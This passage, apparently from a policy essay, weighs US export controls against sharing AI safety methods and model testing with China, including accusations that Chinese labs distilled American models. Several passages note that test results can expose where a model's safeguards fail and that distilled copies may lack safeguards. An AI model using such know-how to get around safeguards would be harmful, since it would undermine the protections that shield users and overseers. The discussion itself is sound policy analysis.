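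Sharing AI safety methods is riskier than sharing nuclear weapon locks in one way and safer in another. Some safety methods make a model more useful, whereas a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. But a lab can explain how it trains a model to refuse dangerous requests without disclosing the model's weights, while an engineer in the 1990s could hardly explain a modern weapon lock without disclosing some of the weapon's design.

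### The security case for the rules

One argument for keeping the rules as they are is that sharing safety techniques could also help China's military. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the most successful safety technique so far, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers they prefer. Bucknall and colleagues cite it as a safety technique that also improved performance. Commanders are reluctant to rely on a system that behaves unpredictably, so a method that made a Chinese model dependable could bring it into military service sooner.

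Tests carry a similar risk. A developer who wants a model that can break into networks needs a way to measure progress, such as a good test of hacking skill. Detailed test results for an American model can also show an attacker where its safeguards fail. Sheehan, who favours exchanging testing methods, accepts that there is sometimes "a fine line" between learning to test for an ability and learning to build it. He also notes that technical research on the safety of advanced models is more established in the United States than in China, so in early exchanges most of the information would probably go from the United States to China.

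Joint testing also creates security risks because it gives outsiders access to the model. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert consulted 39 experts for *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) and identified seven kinds of security risk from outside evaluators. These include theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities from its answers, stolen passwords, and access that continues after the test should have ended. Evaluators who can only type questions can do less damage than those who can inspect the weights, but they can't run the deeper tests.

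Sheehan responds by comparing the gains in safety and capability. If a technique would make a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, he thinks Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it, since an accident with a Chinese model could harm people elsewhere. This comparison is sensible, but nobody knows how to produce such percentages. The calculation also depends on how the model is used. A 2% improvement might matter a lot to the Pentagon in a system that finds weaknesses in military networks, but hardly at all in a customer-service chatbot.

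Another reply is that the knowledge is spreading anyway. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) repeats an observation by AI Frontiers that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk evaluations use shared methods and are converging with American and British ones. According to the Singapore document, downloadable models are an estimated three to twelve months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. If a lead lasts less than a year, a small hint helps a rival less. But a supporter of the rules could answer that in a close race, a lead of even a few months is worth protecting.

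Sheehan expects that some future safety advances could come from Chinese researchers. American export rules wouldn't stop a Chinese lab from sharing them, but the lab might be less willing to share if American labs could offer only published work in return.

### Accusations that Chinese developers copy models

American labs and officials more specifically accuse Chinese companies of distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of American ones. These accusations make any proposal to share with China harder to defend in Washington. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models to train one of its own. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was substantial evidence of this. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million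 exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic also warned that distilled models may lack the original's safeguards.

DeepSeek answered the earlier accusation during peer review of its paper on the R1 model, which *Nature* published in September 2025. It told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying examples of reasoning from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that it had trained the underlying model on web pages, which contain some text written by other companies' chatbots. That text would explain some resemblance between the models without deliberate copying. DeepSeek's answer came before Anthropic's accusation, so it doesn't address the fraudulent accounts. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's figures without the account records.

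If the accusations are true, they are a good reason to be careful about giving Chinese testers access to a model. They are a weaker reason to restrict the sharing of documents, because the alleged copying went through ordinary customer accounts, and a ban on sending BAAI a private test method would not have prevented it. Export law may not have forbidden the copying either, because BIS has long advised that using software on an American server is not an export.

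A lab can also use these numbers to set limits. If each of the twelve people on the Geneva team asked 200 questions a day, the team would need about 18 years to reach 16 million exchanges. But Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, and the same team would reach that number in two months. Automated tests could reach it in days. A lab therefore can't assume that a small team is harmless.

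### What happened to joint research

Joint research by American and Chinese scientists has been falling as a share of publications. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years, told The Wire China that collaboration in AI peaked in 2019. Mengye Ren, a computer scientist at New York University, told the magazine that he now saw very few collaborations, "if any", and that colleagues worried about even giving a talk at a Chinese university.

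The evidence on AI safety is older. Bucknall and colleagues found that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the country whose researchers most often wrote safety papers with Americans, and that it had kept that position. Their figures leave out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so they cannot show what happened after the chip controls of October 2022 or after BIS later listed Zhipu and BAAI. Most American safety papers had no foreign co-author, which limits how much any restriction on China could have reduced the total.

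Export rules are only one possible cause of the decline. Several other things changed at about the same time.

| Possible cause | When it began | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutions under the China Initiative, a US campaign against economic espionage | 2018; ended in 2022 | Researchers name it as a cause; it fell mainly on scholars of Chinese heritage |
| Export rules | Huawei listed in May 2019, Chinese AI companies from October 2019, chip controls in 2022 | American companies left some standards meetings; no figure for joint papers |
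| Visa limits for some Chinese graduate students | 2020 | Researchers name visas as a cause; no estimate of the effect on AI safety |
| Closed borders during the pandemic | 2020 | The timing fits, but online work continued |
| China's own restrictions | Export limits on some AI technology in 2020; reported travel warnings to AI researchers in 2025; the NeurIPS boycott in 2026 | Some Chinese researchers decided not to submit papers to NeurIPS |

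The timing is weak evidence that export rules started the decline. The peak came in 2019, when BIS listed Huawei and several Chinese AI companies, but three years before the main chip controls. A joint paper can take a year or more to appear, so some of the work missing from 2020 would have had to begin before the listings.

There is also a legal reason to doubt that the rules directly caused much of the fall in joint papers. These papers are meant for publication, and the rules exclude published information and fundamental research, which covers most of what their authors exchange. Export law could still have contributed by making people afraid to collaborate, for example when university lawyers discourage any contact with a listed institute, or by restricting the unpublished code and chips that a project uses.

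Surveys are better at showing that scientists are afraid than at showing why. In *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, and 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers. The survey covered many sciences and followed the China Initiative, so it is better evidence of fear of investigations than of fear of the EAR. The people who answered may also have been more worried than those who didn't.

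The clearest case against export rules is still the retreat of American companies from standards work after Huawei's listing, though the evidence for it is testimony rather than a count. Nobody seems to have published a count of AI safety projects abandoned because of export rules, or a survey of safety researchers that separates the effect of these rules from that of visas and prosecutions. A useful first study could compare how often American researchers wrote papers with BAAI before and after its listing in March 2025, using unlisted Chinese institutes as a control. Because the listing doesn't forbid joint papers, the study would measure overcaution more than the law's direct effect.

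### What would change without the rules

Without a count, the best available test is to ask what else an American lab would share if BIS withdrew its controls. Public papers and conference talks would be unaffected, as would most unpublished test methods, because a lab can already send those to an unlisted body such as CAICT.

Lifting the rules might not change access to unreleased models much either. Hurel and colleagues report that developers already restrict outside evaluators because of security concerns, and those evaluators mostly come from friendly countries. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving the British institute early access, although no export order was in force. A company that is cautious with British officials is unlikely to invite Chinese ones just because it no longer needs a licence.

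Government exchanges face an obstacle that changing the EAR would not remove. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that neither government has an institutional structure that combines the ability to test models with authority over national security. An American tester might have to consult several departments before answering a Chinese question, and a Chinese official would have the same difficulty.

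The biggest change would be for listed institutes. A lab could send BAAI an unpublished scoring method or give Zhipu a private report on a dangerous fault in its model. The security argument for the rules is weakest here, because the lab can already send the method to most Chinese universities and publish the fault for everyone, including people who would exploit it. For the fault, the rules prevent only the more careful option of telling Zhipu privately. Supporters of the listing could reply that a military supplier should get no help of any kind, but that is a reason to punish the institute and doesn't show that the exchange is dangerous.

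Withdrawing the controls would also lift restrictions on material that most people would want to keep back, such as the 20 pathogen protocols in the Geneva test and unpublished ways to build attack code. Requiring a licence for these seems reasonable even when the recipient is Swiss, though the long wait for a decision is harder to justify.
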